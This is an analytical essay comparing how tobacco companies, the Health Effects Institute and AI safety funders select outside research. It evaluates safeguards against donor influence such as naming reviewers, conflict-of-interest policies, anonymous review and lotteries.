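The most detailed records of how companies choose outside research come from the tobacco industry, because lawsuits and leaks made its private papers public. The industry is not typical, since tobacco companies lost a federal racketeering case over what they told the public. But its records help show how far a company can steer research when honest outsiders do the reviewing, a question that AI grant programs leave open.

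### A panel with no tobacco employees

In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised to pay for research into smoking and health. They advertised in 448 newspapers that experts "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would screen the proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The body they created became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

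The companies kept their promise for most of the council's money. Harmon McAllister, the council's scientific director from 1991 to 1999, described the process in written testimony for the tobacco companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. A Scientific Advisory Board judged the applications. Apart from the scientific director, its members worked at universities, hospitals and research institutes, and none had ever worked for a tobacco company. By contrast, the committee planned for the AI Safety Fund was to include experts from AI companies.

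Researchers first sent in a short application. The council's staff scientists picked three board members who knew the subject to rate it, and invited the best applicants to send a longer application. Two members then wrote detailed reviews, sometimes with help from an outside expert. The whole board met in New York for two or three days, discussed all but the weakest applications, and scored each one from 1 to 5 by secret ballot.

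The staff averaged the scores, and the scientific director, a council employee, made the final decisions. He usually followed the ranking, but he might choose a slightly lower-rated lung project over a heart project to keep a balance between fields. Each board member wrote up 15 to 20 of the roughly 100 applications in a round, so the board could read them far more carefully than anyone could read the 2,700 proposals for OpenAI's Fast Grants.

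McAllister worked for the council for 21 years and then became a consultant who was available to testify for it, so he is not a neutral witness. But a private memo supports him on the main point. In March 1977, Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote to another executive that he was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council had paid for tests on mice, the Los Angeles Times reported. In some of the tests, researchers tried to produce tumours by injecting the mice with condensate from tobacco smoke. Pepples added that a lawyer at one of the industry's main law firms hadn't known about them either. If the companies had been choosing the grants, the two men would probably have known about the tests.

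The board also backed some excellent science. In 1984, it approved a proposal by Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, to study how certain genes promote tumours. A board member from the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, gave the proposal an A for both merit and relevance, and Varmus received $120,000. Two years later, the institute made the board member leave because it did not want him on a board that could benefit the tobacco industry.

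### Good research on something else

Varmus was studying cancer rather than cigarettes. James Glenn, who led the council, told a House subcommittee in 1994 that no more than 10 per cent of its grants involved smoking or tobacco. McAllister explained that Glenn meant experiments with smoke or its ingredients and studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, which scientists had done decades earlier.

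John Craighead, a pathologist and former board member, testified in the 1990s that he had resigned in 1977 because the council concentrated too much on the basic causes of disease and too little on tobacco itself. His resignation letter mentioned only other commitments, and he later showed interest in rejoining, so he may have objected less strongly at the time than he later testified. The 10 per cent figure is better evidence of the council's emphasis than his recollection.

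A cigarette company can benefit from this kind of research without changing any application's score. A study of tumour genes does not help a smoker decide whether to quit, but the company can cite it as evidence that it wants answers. Industry lawyers did cite the council's spending in smokers' lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times. The board may have drifted towards basic biology without company pressure, because biomedical scientists tend to find genes more interesting than another comparison of smokers and non-smokers. In that case, the companies only had to appoint good biologists to get this benefit. The two sides also disputed in court who actually chose the board's members.

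The council would not fund work on the commercial side of cigarettes, including their design and the health effects of different brands. McAllister understood that this rule came from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may do together. He may well be right, but the rule meant that reviewers never had a chance to recommend a study of whether some brands were worse than others, which smokers would have wanted to know. AI developers that fund research jointly could give the same reason for not comparing the safety of their models, though none is known to have done so.

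### Projects chosen by lawyers

From about 1966 to 1990, the council also paid for "special projects" that the advisory board did not review. A council president wrote out the procedure by hand. Someone identified only as "X" first took the idea and its cost to the scientific director for appraisal. If he approved, the idea's sponsor had to get the agreement of the participating companies' general counsel, their top lawyers. The researcher formally applied only after that.

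The scientific director could therefore stop a weak project, but the lawyers chose among the rest for reasons other than scientific interest. Pepples wrote in 1978 that the industry's research effort included special projects meant to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses", according to the Los Angeles Times. Some grantees studied explanations other than smoking for the high rates of heart disease and lung cancer among smokers. In the 1980s, the special projects included many studies of second-hand smoke, one with a budget of $855,000, and the program paid scientists who testified before Congress and state legislatures, according to PBS's *Act III, Scene 3*.

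In 1981 the council rejected an ordinary grant application from Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University. The lawyers then gave him special project money to study genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that there was "no quid pro quo" and that he didn't think anyone had restricted his findings.

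He may be telling the truth. In 1978, three years before the council rejected him, he co-wrote an article criticising doctors' advice to give up cigarettes completely. The lawyers could look for people who already held useful views and pay them to keep working, so they didn't need to change his mind. A recusal rule would not catch this kind of selection, which doesn't require any tie between the lawyer and the scientist.

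McAllister counted 120 special projects worth about $18 million, compared with 1,335 ordinary grants. Those grants and the council's research contracts totaled about $317 million. He also testified that the special projects were funded separately and did not affect the grant program. This is plausible, but the main problem was that the ordinary grants allowed the companies to present the council as a place where independent scientists made the decisions, while the companies' lawyers ran a different process under the council's name.

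Outsiders had little chance of noticing the special projects, because the council left them out of its annual reports and press releases. Someone who checked every grant in forty reports could have found a well-run program. The projects weren't completely secret. The council told its advisory board about the plan in 1965 and instructed recipients to credit the money as a special project, although many did not. A lawyer at one of the firms involved also said that grantees could publish their findings. But wide press coverage came only in 1992, after a judge discussed the projects in a court opinion and two years after the last payment.

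Pepples also explained why the companies valued the council's independence, even though they had an interest in bypassing its review panel. He wrote in 1978 that a responsible manufacturer needed to know the state of the science, but that a bad result from its own laboratory could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit".

#### What the courts and researchers concluded

The Justice Department's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended special projects and that six cigarette companies approved their recommendations. It also alleged that the lawyers were involved in science partly to bring the research under attorney-client privilege, which keeps certain communications out of court.

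In her final opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) classified the special projects as research directed by the tobacco companies' executives and lawyers. She ruled that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the companies' fraudulent schemes (CNNMoney, 2006). The court found that the companies had violated civil racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld its findings in part (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, 2006).

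An earlier study in a leading medical journal, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), went further, concluding that scientific merit played little role in the industry's choice of outside projects. This is hard to reconcile with the advisory board's secret ballots. The study relied heavily on papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, including memos between lawyers, which naturally deal with the projects lawyers handled. Its conclusion fits the 120 special projects much better than the 1,335 grants.

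### Philip Morris's own program

In 2000, two years after agreeing to close the council, Philip Morris started its External Research Program. The program's stated aim was to help design cigarettes that might be less harmful.

Outside peer reviewers assessed the proposals and a science advisory board gave advice, but an anonymous committee inside Philip Morris handled approvals, where outsiders could not see how decisions were made. Hirschhorn, Bialous and Shatenstein found in *Philip Morris' new scientific initiative* that this structure was nearly identical to that of an earlier industry program on indoor air, which had closed along with the council.

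Most of the named reviewers had previously reviewed for the tobacco industry or taken its grants, but only a minority had done research directly on tobacco or smoking. This weakens the best argument for using reviewers with ties to a company, which is that they know the product.

In the first round, Philip Morris funded 61 of 153 proposals (40 per cent). More than half of the listed researchers had received or applied for tobacco money before. The grants led to 78 papers, 65 per cent of which dealt with the tobacco plant or its constituents. This research was much closer to the product than the council's had been, so a company committee doesn't always avoid studying the company's product. But Philip Morris wanted to redesign cigarettes, and this kind of chemistry is useful for that.

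Hirschhorn and colleagues also found motives in company files that the public announcement had not mentioned. Philip Morris urgently wanted to restore its scientific credibility, and an internal document listed goodwill and finding young scientists among the program's goals. Hirschhorn and colleagues thought the call could be read as asking for evidence in smoking's favour, and they remained sceptical of the program's scientific integrity. A company that wants credibility has reason to avoid funding obviously poor research, but also to prefer respectable projects that are unlikely to embarrass it.

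In 2007, Philip Morris's American cigarette business gave money to the University of Virginia, which set up its own grant program. An advisory board of outside physicians and scientists reviewed how the program worked, including its application and review process. Nobody with a present or past tie to the university or any tobacco company could join the board, according to UVA Health's *UVA program awards $10 million to university investigators to study diseases*. Nine researchers at the university shared $10 million over three years to study diseases associated with smoking. The rules kept tobacco employees off the board, but the company had already limited the grants to researchers there by choosing the university.

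### Donors on opposite sides

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit founded in 1980, has a much better reputation. It funds research on air pollution, including pollution from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers pay for most of its core program in about equal shares.

The EPA regulates the vehicle makers, so each has a reason to complain if the institute favors the other. The four companies behind the AI Safety Fund are rivals, but none of them regulates the others.

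Neither side can choose the institute's studies. Amazon had no vote in its program with the National Science Foundation either, but the institute goes further by having different people commission the research and judge the results. A Research Committee of independent scientists develops the calls for proposals and recommends projects. A Review Committee that had no part in choosing the projects assesses the final reports, so its members have no earlier decision of their own to defend. The institute publishes the committee's comments with the reports. The sponsors can still influence the agenda, because the institute consults them on its research plans.

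The Harvard Six Cities study led to the hardest test of the institute's credibility. In 1993, the study reported that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26 per cent higher than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. When the EPA used it to justify tighter limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality, so it let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis instead.

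A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the data and tried other statistical methods. Its report, published in 2000, gave nearly the same figure for the difference in deaths. The reanalysis received industry money, but its results contradicted the industry groups that had doubted the original study. This is good evidence that the sponsors did not control the outcome, though the reanalysis was under intense public scrutiny and ordinary projects get much less attention.

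The institute has not satisfied everyone. The reanalysis left the raw data private, and opponents of the air rules kept demanding the data for years. Others are wary of the vehicle makers' money. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* lists the institute alongside the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil among the industry entities that funded research on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. It counts four studies funded by the institute and treats the funding as a potential conflict of interest. The paper classes the institute as industry despite its public money and separate committees, though this is not evidence that the four studies were biased.

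### Control without corrupt reviewers

| Program | Where the donors' influence entered | Could outside reviewers have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council, ordinary grants | Total budget and a ban on commercial topics | No, because banned proposals never reached them |
| Tobacco council, special projects | Company lawyers approved each project | No, because the board did not review them |
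| Philip Morris External Research Program | Program's purpose and an internal approvals committee | Only by rejecting a proposal |
| Philip Morris gift to the University of Virginia | Choice of university | No, because it came first |
| Health Effects Institute | Advice on research plans | Partly, because independent scientists write the calls and recommend the studies |

None of these donors had to bribe or even argue with a reviewer. The tobacco council probably had the soundest panel of any program that cigarette companies controlled, but the panel didn't stop the special projects because it never received them. A rule barring company employees from the panel would have changed nothing, because the council already kept them off in practice.

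AI developers also fund research in more than one way. The Frontier Model Forum separates the AI Safety Fund from its direct funding of researchers, and most developers give grants of their own. There is nothing wrong with this, and no sign that anyone has used it as the tobacco lawyers did. But if the AI Safety Fund's evaluators were found to have behaved well, outsiders would still know nothing about the money that did not go through them.

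The Alignment Project's rule that funders may score applications by their own criteria is closer to the Philip Morris design. Under both, a company can let outside experts reject the weak proposals and then choose among the good ones by its own preferences. It is very hard to object to the result, because every funded project is respectable. No company is known to have used the Alignment Project's rule this way.

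### Is Big Tech like Big Tobacco?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the two industries directly. They argued that large technology companies use research funding for four purposes that tobacco companies had pursued before them:

- to present themselves as socially responsible
- to influence events at the universities they fund and decisions those universities make
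- to influence the questions and plans of individual scientists
- to find receptive academics whom they can use

The authors want universities to discuss whether to accept the money at all, and on what conditions.

The tobacco cases fit this list well, since the 1954 advertisements were meant to make the companies look responsible and Rothschild was a receptive academic. Safety grants fit some items better than others. A $200,000 award to one professor is unlikely to change how a university behaves, but it can easily affect what the professor and his students work on for the next two years.

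One objection is that the list fits too many companies. A bank that pays for an economics professorship also improves its image, meets academics and encourages some questions over others. If ordinary corporate giving produces all four effects, finding them at a technology company is weak evidence of its intentions. The tobacco companies' intentions are known mainly from their private papers, and comparing outward behaviour can't provide equivalent evidence about Google or OpenAI.

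This is a good objection to any claim that technology companies are running a deliberate campaign, but a weaker one to the claim that their money distorts research. The council's biologists apparently ended up choosing research that had little to do with cigarettes without anyone telling them how to vote. Whatever the companies intended, the public learned less about smoking than it could have from $317 million of research.

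Another objection is that the products differ. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong in the 1950s, and Kessler found that tobacco companies falsely denied the harm for decades. Funding more research could therefore make a settled question look open. Many questions about advanced AI are still open, since some of the systems that worry researchers do not exist yet, so a grant to study them does not create false doubt. The objection is weaker for harms that current products already cause, because a company could use a call for further study as a reason to delay.

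### Paying to find the hazard

Safety grants also differ from the tobacco lawyers' projects in what counts as success. The lawyers wanted a scientist who could testify that something other than smoking might cause lung cancer. The AI Safety Fund pays people to show that a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a grantee who finds no such danger usually has a less interesting paper. When a grantee does find a danger, the developers can often respond by retraining the model or adding a filter before the next release.

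This difference makes open denial like that of the tobacco companies unlikely in these programs. But research on some hazards could hurt a developer more than research on others. Evidence that a future model might be dangerous can make a company look serious and its technology look powerful, while evidence that today's chatbot gives bad medical advice may drive away customers. A developer could therefore fund research on future dangers generously and leave present harms to others, much as the tobacco council funded research on tumour genes and very little on cigarettes.

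Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' research rarely covers what happens after release, but they found much the same at universities, so the companies can't be the whole explanation. Some people think the future dangers of AI are much larger than the present ones, and a donor who agreed would favor research on them for honest reasons. The tobacco companies had no comparable excuse, because the main danger was the product they were selling.

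The public records also differ. The American court ordered the cigarette companies to publish internal documents, and later extended the requirement to 2021. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds also agreed to improve public access to their files and pay $6.25 million, mostly to support the largest online collection of tobacco documents, according to the Justice Department. No comparable set of internal papers about AI companies' grant programs appears to be public. Outsiders can see only what the people running the programs choose to publish, much like someone reading the tobacco council's annual reports in 1980.

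Honest and dishonest programs would leave the same public record, so a clean annual report is weak evidence of honesty. Most programs probably are honest, and the lack of documents is no reason to assume the worst about AI developers. The papers that exposed the tobacco industry's special projects were mostly routine letters in which lawyers asked one another to approve a grant, and it took a leak and years of litigation to make them public. If an AI company's managers ever chose safety grants for reasons they would not give in public, the evidence would probably be in similar emails.

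## Which safeguards reduce a donor's influence over selection?

A safeguard helps only at the stage of a grant round that it covers. The tobacco council kept company employees off its panel, but company lawyers still chose 120 projects that the panel never reviewed. Naming reviewers takes little effort and lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Hiding applicants' names and awarding grants by lottery do little to offset a reviewer's preference for her employer's methods. Limiting company staff to written advice looks more promising, but no AI safety program appears to have done it.

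### Naming reviewers and their recusals

If a funder publishes its reviewers' names, outsiders can compare them with the list of winners and ask about any ties. This shows who scored and discussed the applications, but not who drafted the call or did the first screening, unless the funder names those people too.

OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI have not named any reviewers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises mainly Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, on grants, names its evaluators, or "recommenders", if they agree. It named six of 12 in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and nine of 12 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

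Two of the nine, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI received the third-largest recommendation of the 2025 round, about $1.6 million. Bourgon and Soares sat on the Main Track, which accounted for only $46,000 of that money. Nearly all of the rest came from a separate group of three, the Freedom Track. This doesn't rule out influence, since recommenders can talk to one another, but outsiders could not have asked whether the two influenced MIRI's recommendation if the panel had been anonymous.

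SFF's recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and vote on whether each conflict should bar the recommender from funding that applicant. A recused recommender can still answer questions. But SFF does not list recusals in its announcements, so outsiders can only assume that Bourgon and Soares withdrew from MIRI's application.

SFF also publishes recommenders' dissent, which is less common. It marks a grant with one asterisk if one recommender wants to publicly disown it, and with two if two or more do. In 2025, it marked a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, with two asterisks.

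Nobody seems to have measured whether publishing recommenders' names changes which projects win. The main drawback is that some people will refuse to serve. Three of SFF's 12 recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, and they might have declined if SFF had insisted on naming them.

### The S-Process

SFF divides the money using the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much each additional dollar would be worth. The curve can't rise, so each dollar is worth no more than the one before it.

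Suppose a recommender has $250,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to a research lab at 10 and the first dollar to a training course at 6. She thinks the lab could use up to $400,000 and the course up to $300,000, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at those limits. The software gives the first $160,000 to the lab, because until then the lab's next dollar is worth more than 6. It splits the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same in both places. The lab ends up with $200,000 and the course with $50,000, and another dollar would be worth 5 at either.

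The software lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it gives a small amount to the applicant that recommender values most, given what the others have already funded, so an applicant needs strong support from only one recommender. As with a golden ticket, this suits unusual ideas but would also let one company employee fund her favourite method. Since 2024, SFF has also used a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. It allocated about a tenth of the money in 2025.

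The donor states how much he values deferring to each recommender, and can simulate what different choices would fund before he settles on one. The recommenders' budgets depend on this decision. The 2025 results suggest how much it matters:

| Track | Recommenders | SFF's estimate beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
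| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |

The Freedom Track allocated nearly eight times as much as the Fairness Track, though SFF had given the same estimate for both. The most likely reason is that Tallinn chose to defer more to the Freedom Track's members.

The S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to recommend grants, does little to reduce the donor's influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had served as a recommender, wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge applicants "according to Jaan Tallinn's charitable goals". Tallinn can adjust the final amounts, talk to recommenders privately and fund anyone he likes outside the process. In its announcement for the second half of 2023, SFF reported that its process had recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but that Tallinn had already given the group $1 million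 on his own. He and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the other donor in that round. A donor may give his own money to a colleague, and SFF published both figures, but it did not publish the connection.

Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2025 he funded METR, a nonprofit that tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. Publishing the recommenders' names doesn't address this kind of interest, because the donor holds it.

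An AI company could use the S-Process to measure its influence over selection. If OpenAI asked three employees and three outsiders to draw curves, it could publish how much money it let each group direct and what each group would have funded alone. Readers could then distinguish a round that employees controlled from an independent one.

SFF also lets recommenders publish their own inputs if they protect applicants' privacy and other recommenders' anonymity. One recommender in the 2026 round criticised SFF in *SFF is very suboptimal*, which describes buggy software, curves that did not match their authors' views, and more work than the promised 30 hours. Recommenders had an hour to skim up to 200 applications, about 18 seconds each. Applicants wait five months between the deadline and a decision.

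SFF's organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and SFF had approved more than $8 million in faster "speculation grants" that spring. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticisms but said SFF had asked them to delay writing about their main concern until it had settled a policy.

Even the critical post credits the process with keeping the giving responsive to the funders' views. That responsiveness is good for a private donor, but it is a problem for a company that wants people to trust its grants.

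Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds tools for the AI safety community, runs a new system called Lightcone Commons that will use the same method with several donors. It expects to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Each donor chooses which evaluators to trust, and donors who want to fund the same project share the cost. This could let a developer contribute without controlling the whole pool, although it would still control its own share. The named donors so far are Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and a fund for reducing AI risk. Several others are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has a stake in an AI company.

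### Written conflict policies

A written conflict-of-interest policy specifies in advance which ties matter, so reviewers don't have to judge their own cases. It protects how proposals are assigned, scored and discussed. Public funders exclude reviewers for many kinds of ties, but those rules may leave a private funder in a small field with no qualified reviewers.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers worked part-time, debated this problem in public. Oliver Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020) set out a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the fund, which he helped manage. The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time it began to close in 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it.

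The draft required few recusals and a lot of disclosure:

- A manager with a close relative among the applicants, or a romantic relationship that was current or had ended less than a year earlier, had cause to withdraw.
- A manager who shared a home with an applicant could vote, but the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant.
- Close friends, meaning people who spent about four hours a month together, also had to disclose the friendship but could vote. So did people who had worked together for more than 50 hours on a significant project.
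- Ordinary friends did not have to do anything.

The fund would generally keep recusals private, so the public would learn about a conflict when the manager had stayed involved in the decision, which is when disclosure matters most.

Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves over close friendships and active collaborations. Another argued that recusal has little downside, because the recused manager can still share what she knows and the others then have to investigate for themselves.

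Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a given project, and that they were also the most likely to have ties to it. The full committee could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant. If the expert recused herself, the others would either turn down a good project or take her word for it, in which case the decision would look more independent than it was. He also thought strict rules would punish applicants for getting to know grantmakers. He preferred to seek more references when a grant's only strong supporters had ties to the applicant.

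This is the best argument against strict recusal in AI safety, and *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, supports its premise. By default, only one manager looked at most applications, and the author provided a second check.

But the argument depends on how little time the LTFF could spend on each grant. Its average grant was about $43,000, while the AI Safety Fund's second-round awards averaged $473,000. The small field is still a constraint, but a fund that awards nearly half a million dollars at a time can pay for a second expert opinion, and can have the first expert explain the proposal to someone who has a week to check it.

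Commenters also suggested an outside board to rule on difficult conflicts. Habryka feared that extra boards would spread responsibility so widely that nobody would feel responsible. One commenter suggested a simpler process from the Australian Public Service, in which an official reports a possible conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a record.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has a similar policy. Its grant investigators update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team then decides on a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusing the investigator. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, which allows for Habryka's point without leaving the decision to the investigator. All staff are also barred from trading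 shares in companies on a restricted list. The lists are private, so outsiders can't check how the rules work in practice.

Neither policy was written for a reviewer whose employer makes the product under study. Habryka's draft came closest. It described a fund manager whose forecasting platform competes with an applicant's, but treated this only as a factor that should make disclosure more likely. The draft has rules about housemates, but a developer that copied it would have no rule for an employee who wanted to reject a test of the company's own model.

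The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, plans to have full-time staff and publish quarterly reports on its grants, but its launch post does not mention conflicts of interest. Some of the LTFF's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started. Lightcone waived its fees of 5 per cent on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. If the new fund's $1 million seed grant is a quarter of the LTFF's balance, as the plan suggests, the waiver is worth about $150,000.

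### Hiding applicants' names

Anonymous review reduces the effect of friendship, fame and rivalry on scores. The best-known example comes from the Hubble Space Telescope, whose managers began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers in 2018. After the panel had ranked the proposals for observing time, it checked that the teams were qualified to do the work.

Strolger and Natarajan (2019) reported in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* that in the first anonymous round for Hubble telescope time, proposals led by women had a success rate of 8.7 per cent and those led by men 8.0 per cent. Men had done better in the earlier rounds on record. With only about 40 winners, one award fewer for women would have reversed the order, so this round alone is weak evidence that anonymity changed the results. The round does show that a panel can choose among hundreds of technical proposals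 without knowing who wrote them.

In an NIH experiment, reviewers scored 1,200 applications with and without identifying details (Nakamura and colleagues, 2021, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes*). Redaction halved the gap between white and Black applicants' scores by lowering white applicants' scores. Some reviewers could still guess who the applicants were.

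Anonymous applicants would be easier to identify in AI safety, where a method often points to one or two groups. More importantly, a reviewer can recognise a method without knowing the applicant's name. If her team invented a way of finding concepts inside a model, she will notice a proposal that extends or attacks it. The evaluators in the medical-school experiment did not see applicants' names, but they still scored proposals differently depending on how close the subject was to their own research.

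Anonymity also conflicts with the criteria most safety funders use. UK AISI and Meridian both scored the applicants' teams, and a funder has good reason to care who will handle a test involving dangerous biology. Hubble's two-step process would resolve most of this conflict. It would be easiest to use at the first screening, where UK AISI rejected about 700 short applications and where a famous name probably has the most influence. UK AISI, the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI are not known to have hidden applicants' names at any stage.

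### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund the outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random. Supporters argue that panels can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality, so a random draw is more honest than choosing by small differences in scores.

The Swiss National Science Foundation tried drawing lots for fellowships for young researchers, and since 2021 it has let its panels do so in all of its programs. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard et al., 2022) proposes a way to decide which proposals enter the draw. The method estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty in that rank, allowing for reviewers who score harshly or generously. A proposal enters the draw if its plausible range of ranks crosses the funding line, so the Swiss lottery is a tie-breaker for a small group.

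The British Academy went further in 2022, when it began awarding its small grants of up to £10,000 by a draw among all applications that passed a quality check. The academy later reported more applications and a more diverse group of winners, and extended the trial. The mix of applicants changed at the same time as the method, so it is hard to say how much of the diversity came from the draw. These results also don't show whether the research was better or worse.

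Lotteries do little to offset a reviewer's consistent preference for one method. In the earlier example, a panel of three reviews 1,000 proposals for 100 grants, and one reviewer adds a point to the half that use her favourite method. Without a lottery, about 59 of the grants go to that half. If the panel instead picks the 200 highest-scoring proposals and draws 100 of them at random, about 57 do, because her extra points also help those proposals get into the draw.

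A lottery does much more to limit the selector's influence. If a company's manager receives 200 approved proposals and may choose any 100, she can leave out every one that might embarrass the company. She can't do that if somebody else draws the winners in public. A lottery would therefore suit the last stage of a program like the Alignment Project, where the rules let donors score shortlisted applications by their own criteria. OpenAI could also have used one for Fast Grants, which received 2,700 applications. Its reviewers could then have focused on finding the good applications rather than ranking them.

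In a lottery, some excellent proposals lose to merely good ones, and donors may dislike paying for research that nobody chose. A lottery is also a bad fit for urgent, specific tasks, such as building a test that only two teams can build. No AI safety program appears to use one.

### Advice without a vote

A funder could also let company staff advise the panel without scoring proposals or voting. The panel would send them specific written questions, such as whether anyone has already tried the experiment, whether the computing budget is realistic, or whether the model will still be available next year. Employees would sign their written answers, and the panel would show the applicant any criticism and allow a reply.

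If company employees submitted signed, written reviews but had no say in who gets the money, the panel would still get most of what they know. A signed review that calls a test "too easy" can also embarrass its author if the test later turns out to be difficult, whereas the same remark in a meeting leaves no record.

Some programs separate advice from decisions, as the Health Effects Institute does with its sponsors and SFF does with recused recommenders. The AI Safety Fund's donors may also have intended the company experts on its planned committee only to advise.

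No trial has tested written advice from company staff, and Habryka's objection applies here too. If nobody on the panel understands the newest models, the members will probably follow the employee's advice, and removing the employee's vote will change little. The panel needs at least one independent member who knows enough to question that advice, such as a former employee or a government evaluator.

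Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle to written advice than to advice given in a meeting, because a company's lawyers might block even a vague warning that an idea has failed. The panel would then lose some useful warnings, but it would also lose the ones no one could have checked, which give a biased adviser the most freedom.

A rule from the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds' parent organisation, could help with the remaining bias. Its draft policy required managers to withdraw from decisions about their own organisations, except when they argued against the grant. The exception works because people rarely argue against their own interests without a good reason. Similarly, when a proposal would test a developer's models, the developer's employees would be allowed to support the study but not oppose it. An employee who knew of a serious flaw could tell the applicant, who could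 fix it before the panel met.
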